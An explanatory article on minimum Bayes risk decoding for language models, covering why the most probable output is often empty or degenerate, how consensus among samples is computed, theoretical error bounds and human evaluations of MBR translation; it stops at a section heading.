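# Minimum Bayes risk decoding: choosing generated text by agreement between samples

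## What is minimum Bayes risk decoding, and why not take the most probable text?

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is a way of choosing a language model's output. The model generates several answers to the same input, and a program picks the one that is most similar on average to the others. "Decoding" means turning a model's probabilities into text, and "Bayes risk" is a statistical term for the expected error of a decision made under uncertainty. Speech recognition researchers developed the method in the late 1990s, and machine translation researchers adopted it soon after. Researchers now also apply it to summarization, code generation and dialogue.

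A simpler alternative to MBR decoding is to output the text to which the model assigns the highest probability. This works well for short answers with one correct form, but it fails in odd ways for anything as long as a sentence. Most of the design of MBR decoding can be understood as a response to those failures.

### Getting a text out of a language model

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Given an input x and the tokens written so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these along a text gives the probability of the whole text. For a text y with tokens w₁, w₂, …, wₘ:

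P(y | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₘ | x, w₁, …, wₘ₋₁)

The last token is always an end marker, so a text can have any length, including zero. A language model is in this sense a probability distribution over texts. Aboulalaâ (2026) cautions in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a highly probable sequence is typical but not necessarily correct.

One way to get a single text from such a distribution is to sample, drawing each next token at random according to its probability. Two runs usually give different texts. Sampling without adjusting the probabilities is called ancestral sampling, and in the long run it produces each text as often as its probability implies. Developers often sharpen the distribution first, for instance by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes the likely tokens even more likely.

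Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at every step. Beam search instead keeps the n most probable partial texts. It repeatedly extends each by every possible token and keeps the n most probable results, stopping when the best one ends in the end marker. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes beam search as prone to repetition, well suited to translation and summarization, where the length of a good output is fairly predictable, and less suited to dialogue or stories.

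Greedy decoding and beam search both try to find the mode, the single most probable complete text. This is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. Neither method is guaranteed to find the mode, because the most probable text can start with a low-probability token. Checking every text is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token translations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

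### What the most probable text looks like

For years, researchers tuned systems to approximate the most probable text without knowing what it was. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to compute it exactly. Each added token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a partial text can only become less probable as it grows. A search can therefore drop any partial text that is already less probable than the most probable complete text found so far. With this pruning, they found the most probable translation for each of the 2,169 sentences in an English–German test set.

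The most probable translation, or mode, was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Exact search, which always finds the mode, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a 0 to 100 measure of word overlap with a human translation. Greedy decoding scored 29.3 and beam search with width 10 scored 30.3. Beam search did well only because it missed the mode in 57.7% of cases. Wider beams missed it less often and produced translations that were too short. Longer source sentences had empty modes more often, and above 40 tokens the mode was almost always empty.

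The empty text can be the most probable output even when the model gives it very little probability. If every token in a good 20-token translation has a probability of 0.7, which is high, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.001 in first position, the empty text is more probable than that translation. The other 99.9% of the probability lies on non-empty texts, but it is spread over so many wordings that none reaches 0.001.

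Correcting for length did not fully solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne forbade translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the most probable translations that remained were only a third to a half as long as the source. Dividing each text's score by its length, a common remedy, brought lengths back to normal. But on the part of the test set where they could run an exact search with this score, the highest-scoring translations got 36.4 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search, so exact search still gave no improvement.

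General-purpose language models show the same pattern. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, ran exact search on LLaMA-7B and found that the mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of the same model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. Many of the non-empty modes had other faults. LLaMA's often repeated the prompt, Guanaco's was often a fragment of the prompt, and Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 prompts. When LLaMA's mode did contain text, the prompt was mostly a factual question with a single answer.

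These are small models from 2023, and exact search on much larger ones would take a great deal of computation. Ordinary beam search on later models gives similar, though less dramatic, evidence. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) used a beam that ranked partial outputs by perplexity, a per-token measure of how probable a text is. Widening the beam from one to four did not change a Qwen model's score, but lowered a Llama model's by 5.4 points and a Mistral model's by 3.9.

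### Is the model at fault, or the mode?

Stahlberg and Byrne attribute their result to a failure of the model, which they think had not learned that a translation must convey the meaning of the source. Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model would have bad modes.

A short sentence might have 20 equally good translations. If a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 junk outputs, picked at random, instead of a translation, a model that learned this data perfectly would give each good translation a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each junk output a probability of ε/10. Each good translation is more probable than each junk output as long as ε is below 1/3. For the abstract of a scientific paper, which might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good translations, that limit drops to about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. One junk example in a trillion is then far more than enough to make junk the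 mode, even though sampling from the model would produce junk only about once in a trillion draws.

The more ways there are to say something well, the less being the most probable text has to do with being a good one. I find this the most convincing account of the empty outputs because it also explains why factual questions don't produce them.

 A factual question has few good answers, so each of them keeps a large share of the probability.

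Yoshida and colleagues do not conclude that the mode should be abandoned. When they fixed the output length in advance, at up to 12 tokens, the most probable texts from a translation model and a story model were nearly always fluent, provided the length allowed a full sentence. They also point out that although a random sample is unlikely to be a degenerate mode, it will tend to contain the model's ordinary errors. If a model writes 100-word stories and each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake, the most probable story has no mistakes, but a typical sample has about ten.

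### A thousand samples and no winner

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) make the fullest case against choosing the most probable translation. They trained systems between English and German on 5.9 million sentence pairs, and between English and both Nepali and Sinhala on far less data. They then drew 1,000 unadjusted samples for every test sentence to examine the models' distributions.

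The distributions were very flat. On held-out test sets, the 1,000 samples covered between 6.9% and 9.1% of the probability for the German pairs, and between 0.2% and 0.9% for the Nepali and Sinhala pairs. The beam search output, which a deployed system would have shown its users, was among the samples for fewer than half of the German test sentences and for 4.8% to 8.4% of the Nepali and Sinhala sentences. Where the empty text appeared at all, it appeared about 1.2 times in 1,000 samples. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode has so little probability that it is close to arbitrary, and they call its failure to represent good translations the "inadequacy of the mode".

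On held-out training data, the samples as a group matched human translations fairly well in length, vocabulary and word order, while beam search outputs differed more and were usually too short. A single sample was still a worse translation than the beam search output on average. But the distribution as a whole contained good information about how people translate, which suggests using all of it and not only the most probable translation.

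Samples of free text rarely repeat, so we can't reliably do that by drawing many and returning the most frequent one. All 1,000 samples were different for 46.7% of the English-to-German test sentences and for 87.3% of the Sinhala-to-English ones. In those cases, every candidate ties for first place, including the empty text if it was sampled.

A vote of this kind counts only exact matches, so it ignores nearly everything the samples have in common. It treats two translations that differ by one comma as no more alike than a translation and an empty output. MBR decoding instead measures how similar two texts are.

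### The rule

The grading is the job of a utility, a function u(y, y′) that scores a text y against a text y′ serving as the reference. If one knew exactly how probable each reference was, one could work out the expected utility of y, which is its average score with every reference weighted by its probability:

EU(y) = Σ P(y′ | x) × u(y, y′), summed over all texts y′

In decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, the best y is the one with the highest expected utility. Older work states the same rule as minimizing expected loss, where loss is utility with the sign reversed. Expected loss is also called Bayes risk, which gives the method its name.

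No one can compute that sum, since it runs over every possible text. MBR decoding estimates it from N samples y₁, …, y_N, which serve as pseudo-references in place of human ones. The output is the candidate y that maximizes

(1/N) × Σ u(y, yⱼ), summed over j = 1, …, N

This average is the candidate's consensus score. In its basic form the whole algorithm has four steps:

1. Sample N texts from the model for the same input.
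2. Take each text in turn as the candidate and compute its utility against every sample.
3. Average these utilities to get the candidate's consensus score.
4. Return the candidate with the highest score.

The procedure uses only the model's outputs and requires neither its probabilities nor a human reference. Probability still affects the choice, because a text that appears three times in the sample serves as a pseudo-reference three times. The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of N.

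Minimum Bayes risk decoding relies on two approximations, which *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) describes. Ideally, the references would follow the true distribution of good outputs, such as the translations that competent people would write. That distribution is unknown, so the method uses the model's distribution instead, and then approximates that with a finite set of samples. More samples reduce the error from the second approximation but not the first, so if the model is systematically wrong, its samples will agree on the wrong thing.

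The candidates and the pseudo-references do not have to be the same texts. In *It's MBR All the Way Down*, a survey and reinterpretation of the method, Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) recommend considering two separate sets, because pseudo-references should represent the whole range of what the model might write, whereas candidates only need to be good. In their summarization experiments, they drew pseudo-references by ancestral sampling and candidates at a lower temperature.

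### Four translations

Suppose a model produces four translations of a sentence, a, b, c and d, all worded differently. An exact-match vote gives each of them one vote and ends in a tie. A utility that runs from 0 to 1 and treats both texts alike might give these similarities:

| Candidate | with a | with b | with c | with d | Average over the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
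| b | 0.8 | – | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| c | 0.7 | 0.5 | – | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| d | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | 0.23 |

MBR decoding returns a. The table leaves out each text's comparison with itself, which the formula above includes. Including it would add 1 to every row's total before averaging, so MBR decoding would still return a.

Candidate d loses because it is unlike the others. It could still be the best translation of the four, since the calculation doesn't compare candidates with the source sentence. The empty text that tied for first place in the vote also loses, because under most utilities it has almost nothing in common with any other sample.

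Suppose the model produces a fifth sample identical to d. A majority vote would return d, which now has two votes while each of the others has one. Averaged over the other four samples, the consensus score of d rises to 0.43, but a and b both score 0.48 because a, b and c broadly agree, while d is an outlier.

### Majority voting as a special case

Majority voting is MBR decoding with the strictest possible utility, where u(y, y′) is 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. A candidate's consensus score is then the share of samples identical to it, so the most frequent text wins. As the number of samples grows, that share approaches the text's probability, and the winner approaches the mode, which is the most probable text. Picking the most probable text is therefore also a form of MBR decoding, with a utility that gives a near-perfect translation the same score of 0 as a nonsensical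 one.

Bertsch and colleagues draw this link to self-consistency, a widely used method for questions with a definite answer. The model writes out its reasoning several times, and a program extracts the final answer from each attempt and picks the most common one. In MBR terms, the utility is 1 when two outputs end in the same answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of their reasoning. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), the researchers sampled 40 outputs per question and got clearly better arithmetic accuracy than greedy decoding on all four models they tried. Voting works for arithmetic because a number has one standard form, but it can't be applied in the same way to a translation, which has no final answer to extract.

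In those results, self-consistency worked best with the sampling settings closest to ancestral sampling, and worse with outputs from beam search. Bertsch and colleagues point out that this is expected if the vote estimates probabilities, since unadjusted samples give an unbiased estimate and beam search outputs do not. They also show that MBR decoding matches range voting, an electoral system in which every voter scores every candidate and the highest average wins, with the samples as both voters and candidates.

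In geometric terms, if more similar texts lie closer together, MBR decoding picks the medoid, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. If the distance is 1 minus the similarity, the totals in the example above are 1.3 for a, 1.4 for b, 1.6 for c and 2.3 for d, so a is the medoid. Unlike a mean, a medoid must be one of the points, so the output is always a text the model generated. This suits text well because sentences have no arithmetic mean. *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) extends the idea to several medoids, each at the center of its own cluster, for uses that need varied outputs.

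### Kinds of utility

The utility defines what counts as agreement, and researchers have tried many. The oldest ones compare the wording of the texts. Edit distance counts the words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Overlap scores such as BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR count shared words or short sequences of words. Embedding-based scores such as BERTScore compare numerical representations from a neural network, so a synonym can count as a near match. Learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET are neural networks that predict the rating a person would give. When the texts are computer programs, a utility can run both and check whether they produce the same results. A language model can also rate one text using the other as a reference.

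The choice of utility metric matters because MBR decoding improves scores most on that metric and also inherits its faults. Bertsch and colleagues cite earlier findings that using BLEU as the utility leads to shorter sentences, and that using COMET leads to more errors in names and numbers.

### From speech recognition to language models

The method began in speech recognition. Recognizers returned the most probable transcript of a whole utterance but were evaluated by the number of words they got wrong. Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997), in *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring*, showed that choosing the most probable transcript does not minimize word errors. Suppose a recognizer gives one three-word transcript a probability of 0.4, and gives 0.3 each to two others that differ from each other by one word and share no words with the first. Choosing the most probable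 transcript gives an average of 1.8 wrong words (0.6 × 3), while either of the others gives 1.5 (0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 1). Stolcke and his co-authors had their system pick the transcript with the fewest expected word errors from a list of likely ones.

Goel and Byrne (1999), in *Task dependent loss functions in speech recognition*, extended the search from lists to lattices, which are compact graphs that hold a great many transcripts. They got modest but significant reductions in word errors on recorded telephone conversations. Their journal article *Minimum Bayes-risk automatic speech recognition* (2000) uses the method's current name in its title.

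Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, brought the technique to translation and described it as "selecting a consensus translation". They took the 1,000 most probable English translations of each Chinese sentence from an existing system, weighted them by probability, and chose among them using several losses. Each loss improved the score it was based on. BLEU rose from 31.2 to 31.5, and the word error rate fell from 64.9% to 64.3%. These gains are small, and the change in word error rate is not significant even by the paper's lenient test, which used 70% confidence intervals.

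When neural networks became the main approach to translation, beam search became the standard and MBR decoding was rarely used. The few attempts to combine the two took their candidates from beam search and needed very large beams. Eikema and Aziz saw this as further evidence that the mode, the most probable text, is inadequate, because a beam collects only texts near it. They instead drew 30 plain samples per sentence and used METEOR as the utility.

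Averaged over all six language directions on the separate test sets, MBR decoding scored 28.8 METEOR, against 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for a single sample. MBR decoding beat beam search by 3.6 points when translating into Nepali and by 4.5 into Sinhala. It lost by less than a point in the opposite directions, and by 2.1 and 3.4 points on the German pairs, where the authors suspected that 30 samples were too few. The comparison somewhat favors MBR decoding because METEOR was used both to choose its outputs and to score them. Picking the best of the 30 samples by comparing them with the human translation would have scored 32.0, so the samples contained better translations than the ones MBR decoding chose.

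## Why should agreement with other samples indicate quality?

Agreement between samples indicates quality when good answers resemble one another more than bad answers do. This is often true, because correct translations of a sentence share the same meaning and much of the same wording, while mistakes can differ from one another in many ways. It stops being true when a model keeps making the same mistake. We can calculate fairly exactly how much a larger sample helps and which errors it leaves in place.

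### Three scores for one text

Because MBR decoding puts the model's distribution in place of the human one, and a finite sample in place of the model's distribution, a candidate y has three scores:

- U_human(y), its expected utility under P_human, the distribution of competent people's answers
- U_model(y), its expected utility under P_model, the model's own distribution
- Û(y), its consensus score over n samples

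Model error is the difference between people's distribution and the model's, and sampling error is the difference between the model's distribution and the samples drawn from it. Suppose a sentence contains an ambiguous word. People would choose sense A 80% of the time and sense B 20% of the time, while the model's split is 60 to 40. This model error does no harm by itself, since A leads in both distributions. But in ten samples, B will outnumber A by chance about one time in six, and MBR decoding will then probably choose B. With 100 samples, B will outnumber A less than 2% of the time. If the model's split were 40 to 60 instead, a larger sample would make B more certain to win.

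### How fast a larger sample helps

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, put a limit on the two errors together. Let y\* be the text with the highest U_human and ŷ the text that MBR decoding returns. Their measure of failure is the regret, U_human(y\*) − U_human(ŷ), which is how much expected utility the method loses by not finding the best text. Adding and subtracting the other two scores gives:

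Regret ≤ [U_human(y\*) − U_model(y\*)] + [U_model(y\*) − Û(y\*)] + [Û(ŷ) − U_model(ŷ)] + [U_model(ŷ) − U_human(ŷ)]

The outer brackets hold the model error and the inner ones the sampling error. A fifth difference, Û(y\*) − Û(ŷ), drops out because ŷ has the highest consensus score of all candidates, so the difference can't be positive as long as y\* is also a candidate. A few dozen samples will rarely include the best possible text, so the result is about ranking candidates, not finding good ones.

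For utilities between 0 and 1, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ:

Regret ≤ 3√(ln(1/δ) / n) + (36/n)√(d ln d) + 2W(P_human, P_model)

Here d is the number of dimensions in the numerical representation of a text, and W is a distance between the two distributions. The first term shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so halving this term takes four times as many samples. The second term shrinks faster. The formula does not include the number of possible texts, just as the margin of error of an opinion poll depends on the number of people polled and hardly at all on the size of the country.

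The last term does not contain n, so drawing more samples does not reduce it. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability between texts needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement between texts that the utility treats as similar counts for little. A model can therefore give the wrong probability to every wording and still do well, provided it gives about the right total to each group of similar texts. W barely changes if the model writes "begin" where people write "start", but it grows if the model moves probability to a different meaning. This is a much weaker requirement than that of MAP decoding, which needs the single most probable text to be good.

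The proof assumes that the utility is an inner product, meaning that each text has a vector and the utility of two texts is the sum of the products of their vectors' corresponding entries. Ichihara and his co-authors name BERTScore as a utility that fits this assumption. Learned metrics such as COMET and MetricX, which matter most in current translation work, do not fit it. The analysis covers plain random sampling and temperature sampling, but not beam search or the truncated sampling methods that many MBR systems use.

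The formula is also too loose to predict how many samples a real system needs. With 1,000-dimensional vectors, the second term alone stays above 1, the largest possible regret, until n passes about 3,000. Ichihara and colleagues checked their bounds only in simulations with 10,000 artificial outputs and four-dimensional vectors, and did not prove that the bounds are tight.

The square-root rate doesn't depend on the inner-product assumption, however. If one fixes k candidates in advance and draws n pseudo-references separately, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all k consensus scores are within √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)) of their true values under the model. This holds for any utility between 0 and 1, including COMET and MetricX once they are rescaled to that range. With 100 candidates, 100 pseudo-references and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.19.

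The paper derives a similar bound for MAP decoding, with the same rate but a larger constant, and suggests that this may help explain why MBR decoding does better in practice. That argument is weak, because a smaller upper bound on an error doesn't imply a smaller error, and because the regret for MAP decoding is a difference between the probabilities of single texts, which is close to zero for long texts whichever text is chosen.

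### Scattered errors and shared errors

Suppose a model translates a sentence containing an idiom ten times. Seven of the translations render the idiom word for word, which is wrong, and three get it right. Two translations from the same group have a similarity of 0.9 and two from different groups 0.5, because the rest of the sentence is much the same in all of them. Counting a text's similarity to itself as 0.9 too, to keep the sums simple, the consensus scores are:

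- Wrong translation: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78
- Right translation: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62

MBR decoding returns a wrong translation here, although a single random sample would have been right 30% of the time. If the model's true rate is also 30%, correct translations are the majority in 22% of sets of three samples and 8% of sets of eleven, so drawing more samples makes the error more likely.

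Now suppose the seven wrong translations are wrong in seven different ways, each with a similarity of 0.5 to every other sample. Each of them scores 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. The right translations still score 0.62, so this time one of them is chosen, even though seven of the ten samples are wrong. Consensus removes scattered errors but keeps shared ones, so the outcome depends more on how alike the errors are than on how many there are.

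Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this by replacing a share of the translations in their training data with copies of the source sentence. They trained systems on this data and compared beam search with MBR decoding over 100 samples. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, around half of the beam search outputs were copies, but fewer than 10% of the MBR outputs were. Like the empty text, a copy can be the most probable output, but its consensus score is low because it looks nothing like the translations that make up most of the sample. With 5% to 25% copies in the training data, MBR decoding scored more than 10 BLEU points higher than beam search on Arabic to German.

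They found the same with hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source. Hallucinations had lower consensus scores than other samples, and fewer of them reached the final output. That may be why a system trained on medical text did better with MBR decoding than with beam search in two of four unfamiliar domains. On familiar text without added copies, MBR decoding with their word- and character-overlap utilities came close to beam search but did not beat it.

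The same mechanism penalizes anything unusual, including rare words that are correct. A rare word appears in few samples, so a candidate containing it matches few pseudo-references at that point. Müller and Sennrich observed that MBR outputs overuse common words and underuse rare ones, though less than beam search outputs do.

Majority voting has the same weakness. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), which tests how well language models check mathematical reasoning step by step, concludes that voting helps only when a model's errors are noisy rather than systematic. On one measure with altered test items, GPT-OSS 20B fell from 76.3% to 32.0% when it used voting. If the measure is plain accuracy, voting cannot explain the whole fall. A model that is right 76% of the time must be right more often than not on at least 53% of the items, so a large enough vote would score at least 53%. In that case,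 something else in the set-up probably changed too. Voting did help Qwen3-14B after it was fine-tuned on the task, when its remaining errors were presumably more random.

### Bias, diversity and the way one samples

Each pseudo-reference can be seen as a judge that gives every candidate a score. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, use this view to split the error of the consensus score into two parts. Let q be the quality people would assign to a candidate, uⱼ its utility against pseudo-reference j, and ū the average of those utilities. Then:

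(q − ū)² = average of (q − uⱼ)² − average of (ū − uⱼ)²

The first average, called "bias" here, is the typical squared error of a single judge. The second, called "diversity", is how much the judges differ from one another. The equation is exact, and researchers have used it since the 1990s to study ensemble learning, which combines the predictions of several models.

Take a candidate with a true quality of 0.7. If two pseudo-references both give it 0.5, the bias is 0.04, the diversity is 0 and the squared error is 0.04. If they give it 0.5 and 0.9, the bias is still 0.04, but the diversity is also 0.04 and the squared error is 0, because the two scores are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. If they give it 0.3 and 0.7, the diversity is again 0.04, but the bias is 0.08, so the squared error is 0.04. Disagreement between pseudo-references therefore helps only if their individual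 errors don't rise by the same amount. Kamigaito and colleagues prove that bias and diversity share a common term, so raising diversity tends to raise bias, and that diversity must approach zero as bias does.

Choosing a sampling method largely means choosing a balance between bias and diversity. Ancestral sampling yields varied pseudo-references, some of them poor. Top-k sampling, which allows only the k most probable tokens at each step, yields better and more uniform ones. Kamigaito et al. compared sampling methods on translation, summarization and image captioning. On all but one dataset, ancestral sampling had the highest bias and top-k sampling the lowest. Ancestral sampling still sometimes gave the best results because of its diversity. Beam search had the lowest diversity.

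Temperature works in the same way. Near zero, every sample is the greedy output, leaving nothing to choose between. At a high temperature, the samples differ greatly, but fewer of them resemble anything a person would write. In the analysis by Ichihara and colleagues, temperature sampling adds a further penalty equal to a distance between the model's original distribution and the altered one, which also does not depend on n. But this penalty is only part of an upper bound, and it applies even if the change brings the samples closer to what people write.

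Changing how pseudo-references are drawn does seem to help. In *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024) held the candidates fixed and varied only the method for drawing the 100 pseudo-references, using COMET as both utility and score. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, which at each step keeps the smallest set of tokens that covers 90% of the probability, was the best method in all four translation directions between English and German or Russian. Beam search was the worst in all four. For German to English, the scores ranged from 85.62 to 86.04, compared with 84.38 for ordinary beam search without MBR, so the choice of sampling method mattered less than using MBR at all. For drawing candidates, the best method was epsilon sampling, which drops every token below a fixed probability, here 2%.

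Ohashi and colleagues then asked what the better pseudo-references had in common. If samples represent human translations well, a real human translation should not be an outlier among them. They checked this with standard outlier tests, including one that averages the distance from the human translation to its 50 nearest pseudo-references. MBR decoding did better when the human translation was less of an outlier, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.94 for that test. Earlier work had proposed the total probability covered by the samples as the explanation, but its correlation with performance was 0.35 or less. This is the most direct evidence that the gap between the model's distribution and the human one is what matters, but it is thin because each correlation rests on only six sampling set-ups.

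Kamigaito and his co-authors also explain that if the samples are independent of one another given the right answer, each new one adds information, but less than the one before. In their captioning test on the NoCaps dataset, going from 4 to 8, 16, 32 and 64 pseudo-references raised the score from 42.9 to 45.3, 46.8, 47.8 and 48.6. At the square-root rate, each doubling should gain about 70% as much as the previous one, which roughly fits the gains of 2.4, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8. Their English–German translation scores hardly changed after eight pseudo-references.

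### Weighting pseudo-references by probability

Sampling error comes partly from using counts to estimate probabilities that the model could supply directly. *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2023) removes duplicates from the sample and weights each remaining pseudo-reference by the probability the model gives it. In the paper's example, two texts appear twice each among five samples and a third appears once, so counting gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The model's probabilities for these texts are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which give weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to 1.

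They prove that no other weighting of the sampled texts comes closer to the model's distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Plain MBR decoding needed about twice as many samples to get equally close. With BERTScore as the utility, the weighted version had the higher BLEU score in 43 of 56 translation settings, and in 47 of 56 with a correction for length. The gains were largest when there were few samples. With one sampling method on German to English, weighting raised BLEU from 31.26 to 32.01 with 4 samples and from 35.77 to 35.86 with 256.

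Weighting by probability also brings back some of the problems of choosing the most probable text. Probabilities of whole texts often differ by factors of hundreds or more, so one pseudo-reference can get nearly all the weight, and short texts have an advantage. On the news summarization dataset XSum, weighting reduced the average summary length from 87% to 78% of that of the human summaries. It also lowered BLEU in most ancestral sampling settings. For short restaurant descriptions written by a Mistral model, BLEU with 64 samples fell from 22.3 to 16.1, or to 22.0 with the length correction. Jinnai and colleagues suspect that the model's descriptions were not good enough for the method to work.

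### Scoring in both directions

Many utilities give a different result when the two texts trade places. BLEU, for instance, is based on how much of the candidate appears in the reference, so a short candidate can match a long reference better than the other way round. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* therefore uses both directions. It turns utilities into shares, so that P(h | r) is candidate h's share of all the utility that the candidates get against pseudo-reference r, and P(r | h) is the reverse. P(h) and P(r) are overall weights for the candidate and the pseudo-reference. The output is the candidate h that maximizes:

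Σ √(P(r | h)^α × P(h)^β × P(h | r)^γ × P(r)^δ), summed over all pseudo-references r

Setting γ and δ to 1 and the other exponents to 0 gives ordinary MBR decoding, apart from the square root. The researchers tried exponents from 0 to 2 in 12 translation settings and then repeated the search on summaries and captions. The best values depended mainly on the utility and very little on the task. Giving P(r) more weight helped with BLEU and BERTScore but not consistently with COMET or with chrF, which measures overlap in short character sequences. That may explain why weighting by model probability worked well in the original tests, which used BERTScore, while ordinary MBR decoding often did better in later tests that didn't use BERTScore.

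The method has improved output only slightly so far. Exponents tuned on one year's English–German test set raised chrF on the next year's from 50.05 to 50.18. It is also doubtful that direction explains the gains. Putting extra weight on the reverse term P(r | h) made results worse with BLEU and chrF and clearly helped only with BERTScore. BERTScore gives the same score in both directions, so the improvement there must come from how the formula rescales the utilities.

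### Averaging over several models

Neither of these refinements reduces the model error. Training produces one setting of a model's parameters, but many others would fit the training data about as well and make somewhat different mistakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) averages over several settings or several separate models. The simplest version pools the samples from all of them and runs MBR decoding on the pool. Another version, which takes less computation, scores candidates against each model's samples separately and adds up the results.

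In one experiment, the small model Gemma-2B was fine-tuned with a training method that also estimates how far each parameter could move without harm. Drawing four parameter settings from that estimate raised BLEU on English to German from 19.73 to 20.89, with the same number of utility comparisons as for a single setting. Using four separate training runs raised it to 21.24. For translation models trained from scratch, only separate runs improved results for the same amount of computation; variations on one run did not. Across these experiments, the improvement grew with the diversity of the models' outputs, as the split into bias and diversity would suggest.

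Pooling the outputs of different general-purpose models had a larger effect. On German-to-English translation, BLEU rose from 24.59 for single models to 26.66 with two models and 29.12 with three. Some of that increase comes from using more samples, 30 instead of 10. The single-model figure is also an average over the models, so a pool can beat it simply by including a stronger model. Daheim and colleagues also used low consensus scores to decide when a system should decline to answer, and the remaining answers were better.

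A mixed pool can fix more errors when different models make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, but were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions. Four of those six were genuine shared errors, each caused by a convention or rule of thumb that all four models applied.

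The overlap was much greater in a test on Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, of the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong, on average 87% picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

Choosing models from different companies may not be enough to avoid this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' outputs, found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. Of the combinations it tested, mixing leading commercial models with open-weight ones gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority votes.

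## Does it improve translations and summaries when people judge them?

For translation, the human evidence is mixed. In 2021, professional translators found fewer errors in MBR translations than in beam search translations, but only when the utility was a learned metric. In 2024, annotators judging a much stronger model found no such advantage over greedy decoding when MBR used a single metric, but they did find one when it combined several. For summaries, nearly all the evidence comes from automatic metrics, which are hard to trust because a metric tends to overrate outputs selected using a similar metric.

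### An expert evaluation with professional translators

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues were the first to use neural metrics as utilities in MBR decoding, in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021). They trained models with about 375 million parameters to translate between English and German. In each direction, they drew 1,000 ancestral samples for each of about 1,000 news sentences. The same samples served as candidates and pseudo-references, so each sentence took a million utility calculations. The baseline was beam search with width 4.

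Nine professional translators then marked the errors in each output, with the surrounding document in view. A major error counted as 5 points, a minor error as 1 point and a minor punctuation error as 0.1. The score is the average number of points per sentence, so lower is better. The table gives these scores for the English-to-German outputs, along with scores from BLEURT v0.2, a learned metric.

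| Output | Errors, English to German | Errors, German to English | BLEURT v0.2, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 0.388 | 0.447 | 75.6 |
| Beam search | 2.030 | 0.345 | 71.6 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.855 | 0.323 | 70.5 |
| MBR with chrF | 2.139 | 0.380 | 71.4 |
| MBR with YiSi | 2.445 | 0.307 | 71.6 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 1.571 | 0.302 | 77.1 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 1.661 | 0.272 | 79.0 |

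For translation into German, MBR decoding with the two versions of BLEURT cut the error score by 23% and 18% compared with beam search, and both differences were statistically significant. MBR decoding with chrF or with YiSi, which matches words by their embeddings, did worse than beam search. For translation into English, BLEURT again gave the lowest error scores, but the differences were not significant. Beam search also left less to correct in English, averaging about a third of a minor error per sentence. The human translation into English scored worse than every system because it contained some critical errors.

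The improvement in translation into German came mostly from word choice. Major errors of terminology unsuited to the context fell from 151 to 98 with BLEURT v0.2. Mistranslations fell from 70 to 58, awkward style from 66 to 46 and omissions from 18 to 7.

Freitag and colleagues also tested how well samples can replace a human reference. They picked the sample that BLEURT rated closest to one human translation, then scored it against a second human translation. It got 0.774, while the MBR output, chosen without any human translation, got 0.789. A translation reflects its translator's personal choices of wording, so a sample that matches one translation closely may not match another. Using a thousand pseudo-references averages out such choices.

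### Why learned metrics chose better than word overlap

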